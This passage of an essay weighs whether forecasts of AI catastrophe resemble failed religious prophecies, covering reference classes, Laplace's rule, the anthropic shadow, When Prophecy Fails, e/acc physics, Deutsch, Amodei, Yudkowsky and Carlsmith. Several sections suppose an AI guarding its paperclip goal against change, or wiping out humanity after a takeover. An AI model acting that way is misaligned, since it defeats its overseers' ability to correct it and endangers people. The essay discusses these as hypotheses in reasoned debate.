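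Political commentators use the argument more loosely. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) set his warning beside three earlier ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next decade. President Jimmy Carter said in 1977 only that the world "could" use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. Greta Thunberg's 2018 statement gave humanity five years to stop using fossil fuels but set no date for extinction. Of the three, only Ehrlich's prediction clearly failed, and it was about famine rather than the end of humanity.

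### Counting the failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to turn a record like this into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are alike and independent, and that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first one. It never gives a probability of zero, because a run of failures cannot prove that success is impossible. If all 200 past forecasts failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/202 chance of success, or about 0.5%.

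Even this result does not justify ignoring the warning. A 0.5% chance of losing 8 billion people means an expected 40 million deaths. It is also about four times the sceptical superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which was 0.12%.

The answer depends heavily on the *reference class*, the set of past cases a new case is grouped with. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The ten traditions and the animal species are invented, and the three weapons are a few of those people have feared.

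| Reference class | Cases | Times it happened | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| The same forecasts, grouped into ten independent traditions | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Warnings about bombers, atomic bombs and cobalt bombs: did civilisation end? | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The same three warnings: did the weapon destroy cities? | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Large animal species on a continent that humans have just reached: did the species die out? | 20 | 12 | 59% |

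The second row matters because the 200 dates are not independent. Many of the people who set them were interpreting the same few books, so their failures partly share a cause. The result for weapons depends heavily on what counts as a success. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right that bombers would devastate cities, while nobody ever built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. With only three cases, the 20% mostly reflects Laplace's starting assumption and is weak evidence about weapons.

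The animals come from a reference class that Freitas Groff (2023) uses in *AI Reference Classes* to estimate the effects of superhuman AI. The class consists of species that encountered a much more capable one, including the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived, and the estimate is based on the share that died out. This comparison fits MIRI's argument well, since hunters had no wish to exterminate whole species. But it estimates the risk only on the assumption that superhuman AI arrives. It also leaves out the important difference that people design AI, test it and decide whether to release it, while mammoths had no such control over humans.

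Freitas Groff gives each class a weight and combines the results with a geometric mean, which for three equally weighted numbers is the cube root of their product. Since a single zero would make the product zero, he replaces any zero with the next most extreme value. With equal weights, the 0.5%, 20% and 59% in the table combine to about 8%. Doubling the weight of the failed prophecies lowers the result to 4%, while an ordinary average of the three numbers gives 27%. Combining classes guards against picking one to suit a conclusion, but somebody still has to choose the weights and the kind of average.

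### Yudkowsky and Hanson on reference classes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing about this in 2005, on a mailing list for Extropians. Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases an *outside view* and one based on the details of the current case an *inside view*. People who plan a project from its details usually underestimate how long it will take, and their estimates improve if they check how long similar projects took.

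Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that there is no outside view of AI's arrival. He thought an outside view needed cases that were almost independent and identical, like repeated tosses of one coin, and that no past event was similar enough to AI. He accepted that it works for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because one year's shopping is much like another's. For AI, he said, people offer analogies instead, and they tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

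In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky added that people use the phrase to stop a discussion. Someone who has classed AI with failed prophecies may treat the matter as settled and refuse to hear any argument about AI itself. A doomer could use the same tactic by pointing out that people who expect the future to be just like the past have always been wrong too.

Hanson (2005), in a reply with the same title, said that the method had never required near-identical cases. He also proposed a class for events that supposedly have no precedent, made up of every time someone predicted an event "so different from existing events" that nothing else was similar. This class would include the 1990s investors who thought the old rules of valuation no longer applied to internet companies, and *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a later LessWrong post arguing that ordinary base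 rates can be far too conservative for something as new as AI.

Hanson's reply shows that calling a forecast an exception does not exempt it from comparison. But some predictions in his class have come true. A physicist who warned in 1942 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city would have been right, though nothing like it had happened before. Until somebody collects such predictions and counts how many came true, the class is a good reason for caution but doesn't give a probability. Hanson's own use of outside views also allows for large changes, since he has compared AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which was followed by much faster economic growth.

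Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against people who stop at the outside view. A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about AI should then raise or lower it. He is less convincing when he says that no comparison is possible, because his own argument relies on comparing AI training to human evolution.

### How much a religious sound should count

Suppose someone studies the evidence, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and then notices that the people warning of it sound religious. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how far this should lower her estimate, but only if she knows how often true forecasts sound religious and how often false ones do. Nobody has measured this, so the percentages here are illustrative.

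If 1,000 forecasts each have a 10% chance of being true, we would expect 100 to be true and 900 to be false. Suppose 80% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones sound religious. That makes 720 false forecasts and 60 true ones, so learning that a forecast sounds religious lowers its estimated chance of being true from 10% to 60 in 780, or 7.7%.

A likeness to religion would matter more if true forecasts seldom sounded religious. If only 20% of them did, there would be 20 true forecasts among 740 religious-sounding ones, or 2.7%. If true and false forecasts sounded religious equally often, her estimate should stay at 10%. The size of the change depends on the gap between the two groups. A list of 200 failures shows that nearly all false prophecies sound religious, but not how often true ones do.

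Any honest warning that a new kind of mind might kill everyone will mention vast power and the end of the world, so these likenesses to religion are weak evidence that the warning is false. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about warnings that sound like science fiction. Features that the danger does not require are more informative, such as a leader whom nobody may question, a chosen group who will be saved, or a new date after every failed prediction.

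In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to his essay, Briggs still called the match with messianic prophecy at least "an exceptional coincidence". But he had come to think people underrated another possibility, that the danger is real and so strange that people describe it with Christian stories they already know. If so, the likeness comes from how people describe the danger, and there is more reason to distrust the most dramatic details than the general warning.

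Someone who reached her 10% estimate partly by considering failed prophecies has already made some allowance for the forecast's likeness to religion. If she lowers the estimate again because the forecast sounds like a prophecy, she counts the same evidence twice.

The same test should apply to promises of paradise. Suppose someone gives Elon Musk's forecast that money will not matter in 2036 a 10% chance before considering how religious it sounds. With the same two sets of percentages, the estimate falls to 7.7% or 2.7%, as it did for catastrophe. If someone is 70% confident in the more modest claim that AI will greatly raise living standards, the first set lowers this to 64% and the second to 37%. The second set may be more suitable here, because a person can predict cheaper medicine without sounding religious.

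Optimists also have a reference-class problem, because their record depends on what counts as success. No technology has produced a perfect world, so predictions of paradise have failed as consistently as predictions of doom. But vaccines, electric light and better harvests all count if success means a large improvement. Critics can reasonably cite failed utopias against Musk, but not against someone who expects AI to cure several diseases.

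### Forecasts that nobody could confirm

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to record it. A historian would therefore find no successful forecasts of extinction, however dangerous the past had been. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this effect to argue against Briggs, and suggests that doomsday preachers may, for all anyone knows, be very good at forecasting.

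The idea comes from a paper about natural disasters, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). *Anthropic Shadow* considers an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humans a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets where it did not happen. Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or about 9%, would have the eruption in their past, while the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

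Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that records of past disasters lead people to underestimate the risk. They said that the error is larger for deadlier events, and that historical estimates deserve no confidence for an event that nobody could survive. They were thinking mainly of asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. The LessWrong post *“We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again” is a fallacy* applies similar reasoning to close calls such as the nuclear crises of the Cold War.

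In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that the record of past disasters remains a reliable guide to how often they happen. He accepts that survivors will usually find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because people on dangerous planets seldom last long enough to study their history. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

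His main comparison is with a coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, and each time it does, her dog may bark. The dog never barks. Its silence suggests that there were few heads, but she has already counted them, so she learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Eruptions correspond to heads, and human extinction to a bark. Once geologists have counted the eruptions, humanity's survival adds no evidence about how often they occur. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes an earlier argument of the same kind.

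Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. If Sarah's fishing net has six-inch holes, she learns almost nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. The anthropic shadow seems similar, because people could never find a fatal eruption in their own past. But the cases differ, because people would probably not exist if fatal eruptions were common, while Sarah's net would have had big holes whatever was in the pond. Thomas tests this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have been around even if humans had died out. She and a human would have the same relevant evidence, so they should reach the same estimate.

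His argument convincingly rebuts the suggestion that doomsday preachers might be good at predicting the end of the world. If each of 200 independent prophecies had a 5% chance of being right, humanity would have had about a 1 in 29,000 chance of surviving them all. Survival is much easier to explain if the preachers had no special knowledge. Neither side relies on quantum theories of survival, in which observers always find themselves alive.

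In any case, the selection effect could hide only the fulfilment of predictions of total extinction. If Christ had returned in 1844, as the American preacher William Miller's followers expected, there would have been witnesses. Ehrlich's famines would also have left survivors, as would most collapses of civilisation. The effect can't account for failed promises of paradise either, since people would have been there to see them fulfilled.

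Doomers have a better reply, which doesn't depend on a selection effect. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, but never alongside a superintelligence, so its survival doesn't show what one would do. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural risks in which that history is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. That is a good reason to worry less about asteroids, but not to worry less about AI.

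### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics who expect doomers to cling to their belief after a predicted date has passed can cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), one of the best-known books in social psychology. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21st, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the believers had made only a brief effort to win converts before that date, but afterwards they announced that their goodness had saved the world and sought converts much more eagerly. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

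Newly opened archives contradict much of this story. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, found that the group had sought converts for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent a warning to more than 50 editors and publishers. Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine, although *When Prophecy Fails* reported that apparently none had published it. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

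The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers thought Riecken had special spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry, and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out. He then came back and said his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that the group had saved the world. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

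Other researchers had already failed to find the same reaction in other groups. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts after its apocalypse failed to come, and a Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses won fewer converts after their predictions for particular dates failed. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse leave little to study. This is a selection effect like the anthropic shadow, but a more ordinary one.

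Kelly's findings don't show that people always give up their beliefs when a prophecy fails. Kelly counts only belief in the flood prophecy itself, which the group quickly abandoned. But the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, and Martin went on to lead a new following as Sister Thedra. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can hold up without its most famous case, which seems right because laboratory experiments also support it.

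The case is therefore a poor guide to what doomers will do if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. If they behave like most groups researchers have studied, many will lose interest, as Landau-Taylor says people did after earlier technological scares. Keeping a belief after a failed prediction is also not a reliable sign of religion. Some investors still believed in internet companies after the crash of 2000, and a few of those companies became enormous.

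### When the origin of a belief matters

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail gave him the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. A daydream is a bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments. Similarly, if a doomer got the idea of a hostile superintelligence from a childhood fear of hell, that would not make the idea false.

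The origin of a belief can still matter. Suppose that a woman looks at a clock, believes it is three, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. It would have shown three whatever the time was, so she has lost her reason for the belief. A *debunking argument* works the same way, by showing that whatever caused a belief has no link to its truth. The woman has not learned that it isn't three, so she should go back to whatever she thought before she looked. If she also has a working watch that shows three, she still has a reason to believe it is three.

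A critic who wants to debunk a forecast about AI therefore has to show that the proposed cause produced the belief, that it would have done so whether or not the forecast was true, and that the believer has no other good evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* attributes AI researchers' mistaken predictions to religious narratives, but its evidence is mainly that the two resemble each other. A historical link would strengthen the case. Even then, readers can examine MIRI's four steps without knowing who first thought of them, and anyone who finds the steps sound has other good evidence for the forecast.

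*When Prophecy Fails* shows what can go wrong with the first requirement. The book implied that the early Christians preached so eagerly because the crucifixion had disproved their hopes. If that were the whole explanation, their preaching would be no evidence for what they preached. Several New Testament scholars took up the idea. But Martin's group was the best modern example of the process, and Kelly's account of it suggests that disappointed believers usually drift away. The debunkers had relied on a causal explanation that was largely false.

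Debunking works better against the parts of a forecast that rest on a feeling. Landau-Taylor claims that without the dubious assumptions and calculations, experts on AI doom "just kind of feel a vibe" that it is coming soon. Where this is true, the source of the feeling matters. If a researcher says 95% because everyone he respects says something similar, and he would have said it whatever the evidence showed, other people should give his number little weight. The AI Futures Project's dates would be harder to debunk this way, because the group publishes its calculations and revises them when the data change.

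The same reasoning applies to optimists. An investor with billions of dollars in AI companies has a motive to call AI safe whether it is or not, so his reassurance is weak evidence of safety. His motive doesn't weaken his argument that AI will speed up medical research, since other people can check that argument.

Sceptics' disbelief can be debunked too. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* was written by a student who admits to being extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative, and who accepts that people with other views of religion may judge differently. If true warnings of extinction sound as religious as false ones, a person who rejects every warning that sounds religious will reject the true ones as readily as the false, and their disbelief will have no connection with the facts.

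## Arguments that the universe favours good outcomes

Some optimists think AI will probably turn out well because the universe, intelligence or history tends towards good outcomes. This reason for confidence doesn't depend on what engineers or governments do, and it resembles the religious idea of providence, that God guides events to a good end. Supporters have to show both that the universe tends towards something, such as complexity or intelligence, and that this is good for humans. They usually say much more about the tendency than about why people would benefit.

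### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism has the most ambitious version. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, set out its basis in 2022 under a pen name. Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues roughly as follows:

- Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Life began this way.
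- Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are later forms of the same process.
- The universe therefore favours "greater and smarter civilizations", which find and use more energy.
- People should speed this process up.

He calls this following the "will of the universe", and describes e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Replacing "will" with "tendency" leaves the physics the same but removes the reason to obey it. Bodies tend to age, for example, but nobody has a duty to help them age. A commenter on the essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients for younger living things.

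The duty affects advice about giving. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos calling charity a waste of money because, unlike a company, it is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". He advises people to invest in startups instead.

In the essay, Beff Jezos doesn't promise that humans will benefit, or even survive. He says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. He adds that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. That may be true, but humanity's ancestral species are all extinct. He also expects higher forms of intelligence to have a natural advantage, which is close to what MIRI says. A doomer could accept his physics and conclude that AI will replace people.

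Beff Jezos's best defence is that he cares about consciousness, whatever it is made of. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a rebuttal of the accusation that he doesn't. It identifies as a central point of disagreement his claim that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. If he is right, a future without humans might still contain a great deal of happiness. But he gives no evidence that conscious intelligences would win, and there is some evidence against it. Chess programs beat every conscious player, and bacteria have outlasted many species of animals with brains.

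One argument in the essay doesn't depend on the physics. Beff Jezos argues that an economy is too complex for regulators to predict, so letting many people experiment works better than central control. Economists have long made similar arguments about markets. He supports his argument with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. But fitness in biology means success at leaving offspring, so the theorem can't show that the results of competition are good for anyone.

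### What the physics shows

The essay refers readers to the physicist Jeremy England. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he calculated the minimum heat that something must give off when it copies itself. He compared a system containing one replicator, such as a bacterium, with the same system containing two. Any microscopic process can in principle run backwards, but one that releases heat is more likely to run forwards than backwards. For each microscopic path, the forward probability divided by the backward probability is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

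Averaging over all the paths from one replicator to two turns this equation into an inequality. England published its best-known form in 2013. If g is the rate at which replicators copy themselves and d is the rate at which they fall back into their ingredients, then

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / d)

where ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of k, and ln is the natural logarithm. The minimum is higher for things that grow faster or last longer.

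England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour and has a half-life of four years. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so the ratio of growth rate to decay rate (g/d) is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If internal entropy hardly changes, each copy must release at least 10.5 kT of heat. At body temperature that is about 6.5 kilocalories per mole, close to England's figure of 7. The reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole, which is enough. DNA lasts around 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole, so DNA could not copy itself this fast by the same reaction.

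The result sets a minimum on the heat a replicator releases. The e/acc argument requires that things which release more heat be more likely to exist, but the result doesn't show this. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum falls to zero when growth and decay are equal. Growth therefore requires releasing heat, but the inequality gives no reason to expect growth rather than stability.

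The inequality doesn't measure value either. A bacterium that kills its host has a growth rate and a decay rate, just as a harmless one does. The inequality would apply to an AI that killed everyone and then copied itself across the world's data centres, as it does to people.

E/acc relies more directly on England's later idea of *dissipative adaptation*, according to which matter driven by an outside energy source can become better suited to absorbing that energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, describes how e/acc stretches this into a law favouring ever more intelligent life, and even countries and markets. England's 2012 paper is much more cautious and gives little support to the idea that the universe has a will. He wrote that a physicist can't attribute any more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to those in the sugar it eats. Even "self-replication"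 depends on an observer deciding what counts as a copy.

The inequality may not apply to living things as people usually suppose. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) extended it from one replicator to a population of n, and found that the minimum entropy produced per copy rises by ln(n). For a million replicators the minimum is 13.8 units higher, and it rises without limit as the population grows. No real replicator can produce unlimited entropy per copy, so none can have both a fixed growth rate and a fixed rate of decay back into its ingredients.

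A dead bacterium breaks down into waste, not back into the food it ate. Kolchinsky argues that growth and decay are therefore separate processes, and that no universal law connects their rates to the heat released. He accepts the general physics England used and objects only to this application of it. If he is right, England's figures for RNA and DNA are not strict limits, and e/acc's claims about civilisations have even less support.

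### A universe that wakes up

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, people merge with their machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers, and the universe "wakes up". He thinks that evolution produces more intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and so moves towards what monotheists call God without ever getting there.

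Kurzweil's argument requires love and intelligence to increase together, but according to the orthogonality thesis they need not. If a superintelligence turned every planet it could reach into computers for designing better paperclips, the universe would be full of intelligence, and awake in his sense, but would contain no love and no people.

Kurzweil's best answer is the fifth epoch, in which people merge with their machines. The minds that spread through space would then be humanity's descendants and may keep its values. This would avoid the problem, provided the merger happens before an independent AI takes control. So far, AI has improved much faster than any technology for connecting it to a brain.

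Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) introduces the futurist John Smart's account of the cosmos, which draws on the biological ideas of evolution and development. Evolution is hard to predict, while development follows a regular course, as when an acorn becomes an oak. If the universe develops in this way, intelligent life could be a normal stage and not an accident. But development isn't good for every part of an organism. A tadpole loses its tail, and humanity might similarly be lost as the universe develops.

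### Knowledge as the cure for every evil

David Deutsch, the physicist whom Andreessen quotes in his manifesto, holds that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by somebody who knows how. On this view, if no law forbids a cure for cancer, we lack one only because we don't know how to make it.

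Deutsch's principle is about what people could do, and doesn't predict that they will do it in time. He rejects prophecies of success as well as of failure, and discusses past societies, including ancient Athens, where rapid progress ended. If a patient dies a year before researchers find a cure, the principle still holds, because insufficient knowledge caused her death. Similarly, if a superintelligence kills everyone, the cause will be that nobody knew how to give it safe goals, so MIRI could accept the principle without changing its argument.

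Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who once worked on AI, observes that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Knowing how a virus spreads is useful to a vaccine designer and to a terrorist. Deutsch, who thinks people can discover moral truths much as they discover scientific ones, could reply that the terrorist lacks moral knowledge. The example would then be consistent with Deutsch's principle, but the principle offers little comfort, because people may learn how to make a weapon before they are wise enough not to use it.

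Deutsch also argues against the orthogonality thesis. He thinks a machine with human creativity would be a person, able to criticise any idea, including its own goals. It would be strange if it could invent new physics but never ask whether paperclips were worth making. Bostrom replies that being able to change a goal is not a reason to change it. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to protect the goal. People sometimes give up their deepest aims, but usually because those aims conflict with their other desires.

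### Whether greater intelligence leads to goodness

A more common hope is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. Yudkowsky once believed this. The argument has four premises:

- Some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
- A mind that discovered them would act on them.
- Its actions would be good for humans.

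The best support for the second premise is an analogy with mathematics. Most people would expect intelligent aliens to agree that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that anyone who thinks reason gives people access to moral truth should expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality too, once everybody is smart enough.

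Carlsmith is not convinced. Some philosophers think moral truths lie outside nature and have no effect on it. In that case, he argues, people have no reason to think their moral intuitions match those truths, and an AI would be no better off. Others think moral truth influences what people believe but not necessarily what they want. This makes moral knowledge possible, but it means dropping the third premise. Someone can sincerely conclude that she ought to give more to charity and then not do it. Carlsmith compares an AI that knew what was right and didn't care to the demons of Christian tradition, who know God and rebel anyway.

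People who find the argument comforting tend to take the fourth premise for granted. Amodei worries that an AI could take moral ideas to extremes and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. Although that would probably be bad moral reasoning, anyone who expects AI to understand morality much better than people do can't be sure that people will like its conclusions.

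A more modest version of the argument does not depend on moral truth. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that orthogonality is logically possible but calls it "almost certainly wrong as a prediction" about a superintelligence descended from language models. It argues this mainly on the grounds that such an AI would have deeply held human values and that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation. On this view, the greater danger is that people will use less advanced AI to seize power first.

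The point about human values is the best reply to the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns the systems that companies are building. It also fits Amodei's observation that models pick up humanlike motivations from their training text. But that text also includes a great deal about cruelty and revenge and, as Amodei points out, stories about machines rebelling against humanity.

Even an AI with some human values might not produce a good outcome. One objection in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post on Amodei's essay is that a system with several goals could still devote almost the whole universe to one of them. Suppose one small colony of happy people would satisfy an AI's goal of human welfare, but no amount of computing power would satisfy its other goal. The AI would then devote nearly everything to computing. The people in the colony might live well, but the colony might exclude most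 of humanity.

Whether cooperation would help humans depends on whether AIs need them. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk given in December 2025, Millidge contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than anything else, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. A single dominant AI would not need partners. Competing AIs might have good reasons to cooperate with one another, but that would help humans only if humans still had something to offer. People cooperate with useful animals such as dogs and bees, but have wiped out many species that were not useful to them.

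### Amodei's winning values

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei comes close to saying that good values win in the end. His example is Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture, a free and prosperous society, visits a brutal empire that picks its rulers through a complicated game. He plays by the Culture's values and beats the emperor. Amodei calls those values "a winning strategy" because they grow out of many small steps that are hard to argue with. It is easy to agree that children should not die of preventable diseases, then that this applies to everybody's children, and that people should work together to save them. He thinks similar steps lead to the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed up progress toward them.

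The novel isn't evidence for this, since Banks decided who won. In the novel's world, the hardest problem has also already been solved, because benevolent superintelligent machines run the Culture. A MetaFilter user shared Amodei's essay under the title *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a joke about the names Banks gave the Culture's intelligent spaceships.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is much less confident. He calls the historical link between economic development and democracy very loose, and notes that trade did not make China liberal, though American policymakers had expected it to. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace and democracy as he expects it to favour health, because it will also improve propaganda and surveillance. He describes the triumph of liberal democracy as "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He wants democracies to get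 ahead in AI and stay ahead, which would be unnecessary if good values always won.

The two passages are compatible if the tendency works through persuasion. People who can argue freely may gradually extend fairness to more of humanity, but a dictator with good enough surveillance could stop them. The process also begins with intuitions that most humans share, and an AI without them would have no reason to begin it, however well it understood the argument.

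### "Thousands of worlds"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines the same story playing out on "thousands of worlds", as the astronomer Carl Sagan did in *Contact*. A species learns to use tools, industrialises, invents nuclear weapons and, if it survives those, has to deal with machines that think. Amodei considers part of this story inevitable. He thinks humans were probably bound to create powerful AI from the moment they invented the transistor, and perhaps since they learned to control fire.

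Amodei does not say that most worlds pass the test, though. His image is consistent with nine in ten failing, and no older civilisation steps in to help. Humanity might build the society he hopes for or "succumb to slavery and destruction", depending on "our character and our determination as a species". Unlike an e/acc supporter, who can trust physics to produce the right outcome, Amodei trusts people and says they will have to work for it.

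He gives reasons for that trust. Thousands of researchers are working to understand and steer AI, some companies have said they will accept commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, and a few legislators have passed early safety laws despite political resistance. Anyone can check these facts, though they only show that people are making an effort, not that it is working.

His other reason is that humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute. In his post, Mowshowitz identifies this as Amodei's strategy. History gives the claim some support, since countries rebuilt after two world wars and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people often found that wisdom only after a disaster, when enough of them were left to learn from it, which would be impossible after a mistake that killed everyone.

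### A universe without a protector

Yudkowsky thinks many atheists still expect protection from a God they no longer believe in. He wrote *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) after realising that he had never quite accepted that the future could go permanently wrong. As a child in an Orthodox Jewish family, he took it for granted that God would step in if something became horrible enough, though he did not expect help with small things such as fetching a lemonade.

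To remove this assumption, he invented a thought experiment based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A big enough grid could in principle contain thinking creatures. If somebody ran such a program and the creatures began to torture one another, God could reach into the computer and stop it. But if nobody runs the program and we ask only what would follow from the rules, God can't change the answer, just as he can't change the answer to a sum. In this purely mathematical world, a tyrant can torture innocent people and live happily to old age, because nothing in the rules prevents it.

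Yudkowsky believes that the laws of physics don't rule out any event for being too terrible. He accuses some fellow rationalists of treating democracy, technology or mutually beneficial trade as sacred, meaning that they assume these things can never lead to lasting disaster. This criticism applies to e/acc's faith in adaptation, but not to Deutsch, who says only that problems can be solved, or to Amodei, who says that humanity could fail.

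The thought experiment shows that human extinction is possible, not that it is likely. The same neutral laws of physics also allow people to cure diseases and build safe machines. Yudkowsky recognises this when he says that someone who can't imagine a law-governed universe in which terrible things happen is not yet "ready to argue probabilities". His 99.5% estimate therefore has to rest on his arguments about AI, not on the neutrality of physics.

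Yudkowsky ends with a hope that critics could fairly call religious in function. He would like people to make the future fairer by building in safeguards, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence, so that children might burn a finger but would never be run over. In effect, he wants humans to build the protector that he thinks the universe lacks. Unlike believers in providence, who rely on a protector that already exists, he warns that nothing will protect the builders if they make a mistake.

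### Whether distrust goes beyond the evidence

Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". An ordinary atheist stops believing in God, but a deep atheist also stops trusting nature, tradition, institutions and intelligence itself. Part of the reasoning is that if a good God made everything, people could expect whatever exists to be good in some way, but without such a God they have no reason to expect this. Carlsmith illustrates the point with a box of sand. Someone who shakes the box should not expect to find a sandcastle inside, because most arrangements of sand are not sandcastles. If good outcomes are similarly rare among possible outcomes, they need a special explanation.

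This argument depends on what counts as good. If only avoiding suffering matters, nearly every arrangement of sand is fine. Carlsmith also notes that a hostile universe would be as special as a kind one, so the argument supports indifference, not malice. It is a poor guide to AI in any case, because developers choose the training data, test the results and try again, rather than arranging things at random. They may still fail, but the chance of failure depends on how good their methods are, and we can't learn that by counting possible arrangements.

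Carlsmith's main criticism is that Yudkowsky conflates a willingness to believe whatever the evidence shows, however terrible, with a judgement that particular things, such as parents, governments or natural processes, don't deserve trust. Carlsmith considers that willingness part of thinking honestly. But the judgement could be wrong, and someone who follows the evidence may find good reasons to trust some of these things. Constant vigilance also takes time and energy, so the mere possibility of danger isn't enough to justify it.

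Carlsmith found a small case in which distrust of nature may have gone further than the evidence supported. To show how cruel nature is, Yudkowsky wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults began to eat eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper Yudkowsky had cited. According to one of its charts, adults from those populations ate eggs and larvae less often than control beetles did. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind, and there are plenty of real horrors in nature, such as wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive from the inside.

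Distrust of the universe may be a stance rather than a belief about facts, so two people could agree on every scientific fact and still differ in how much they trust it. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, suggests that personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change a person's stance towards the universe, often through emotion and instinct more than scientific belief. He also explores an alternative that he calls "optimistic cosmism", which values the many things about the universe that nobody could have expected.

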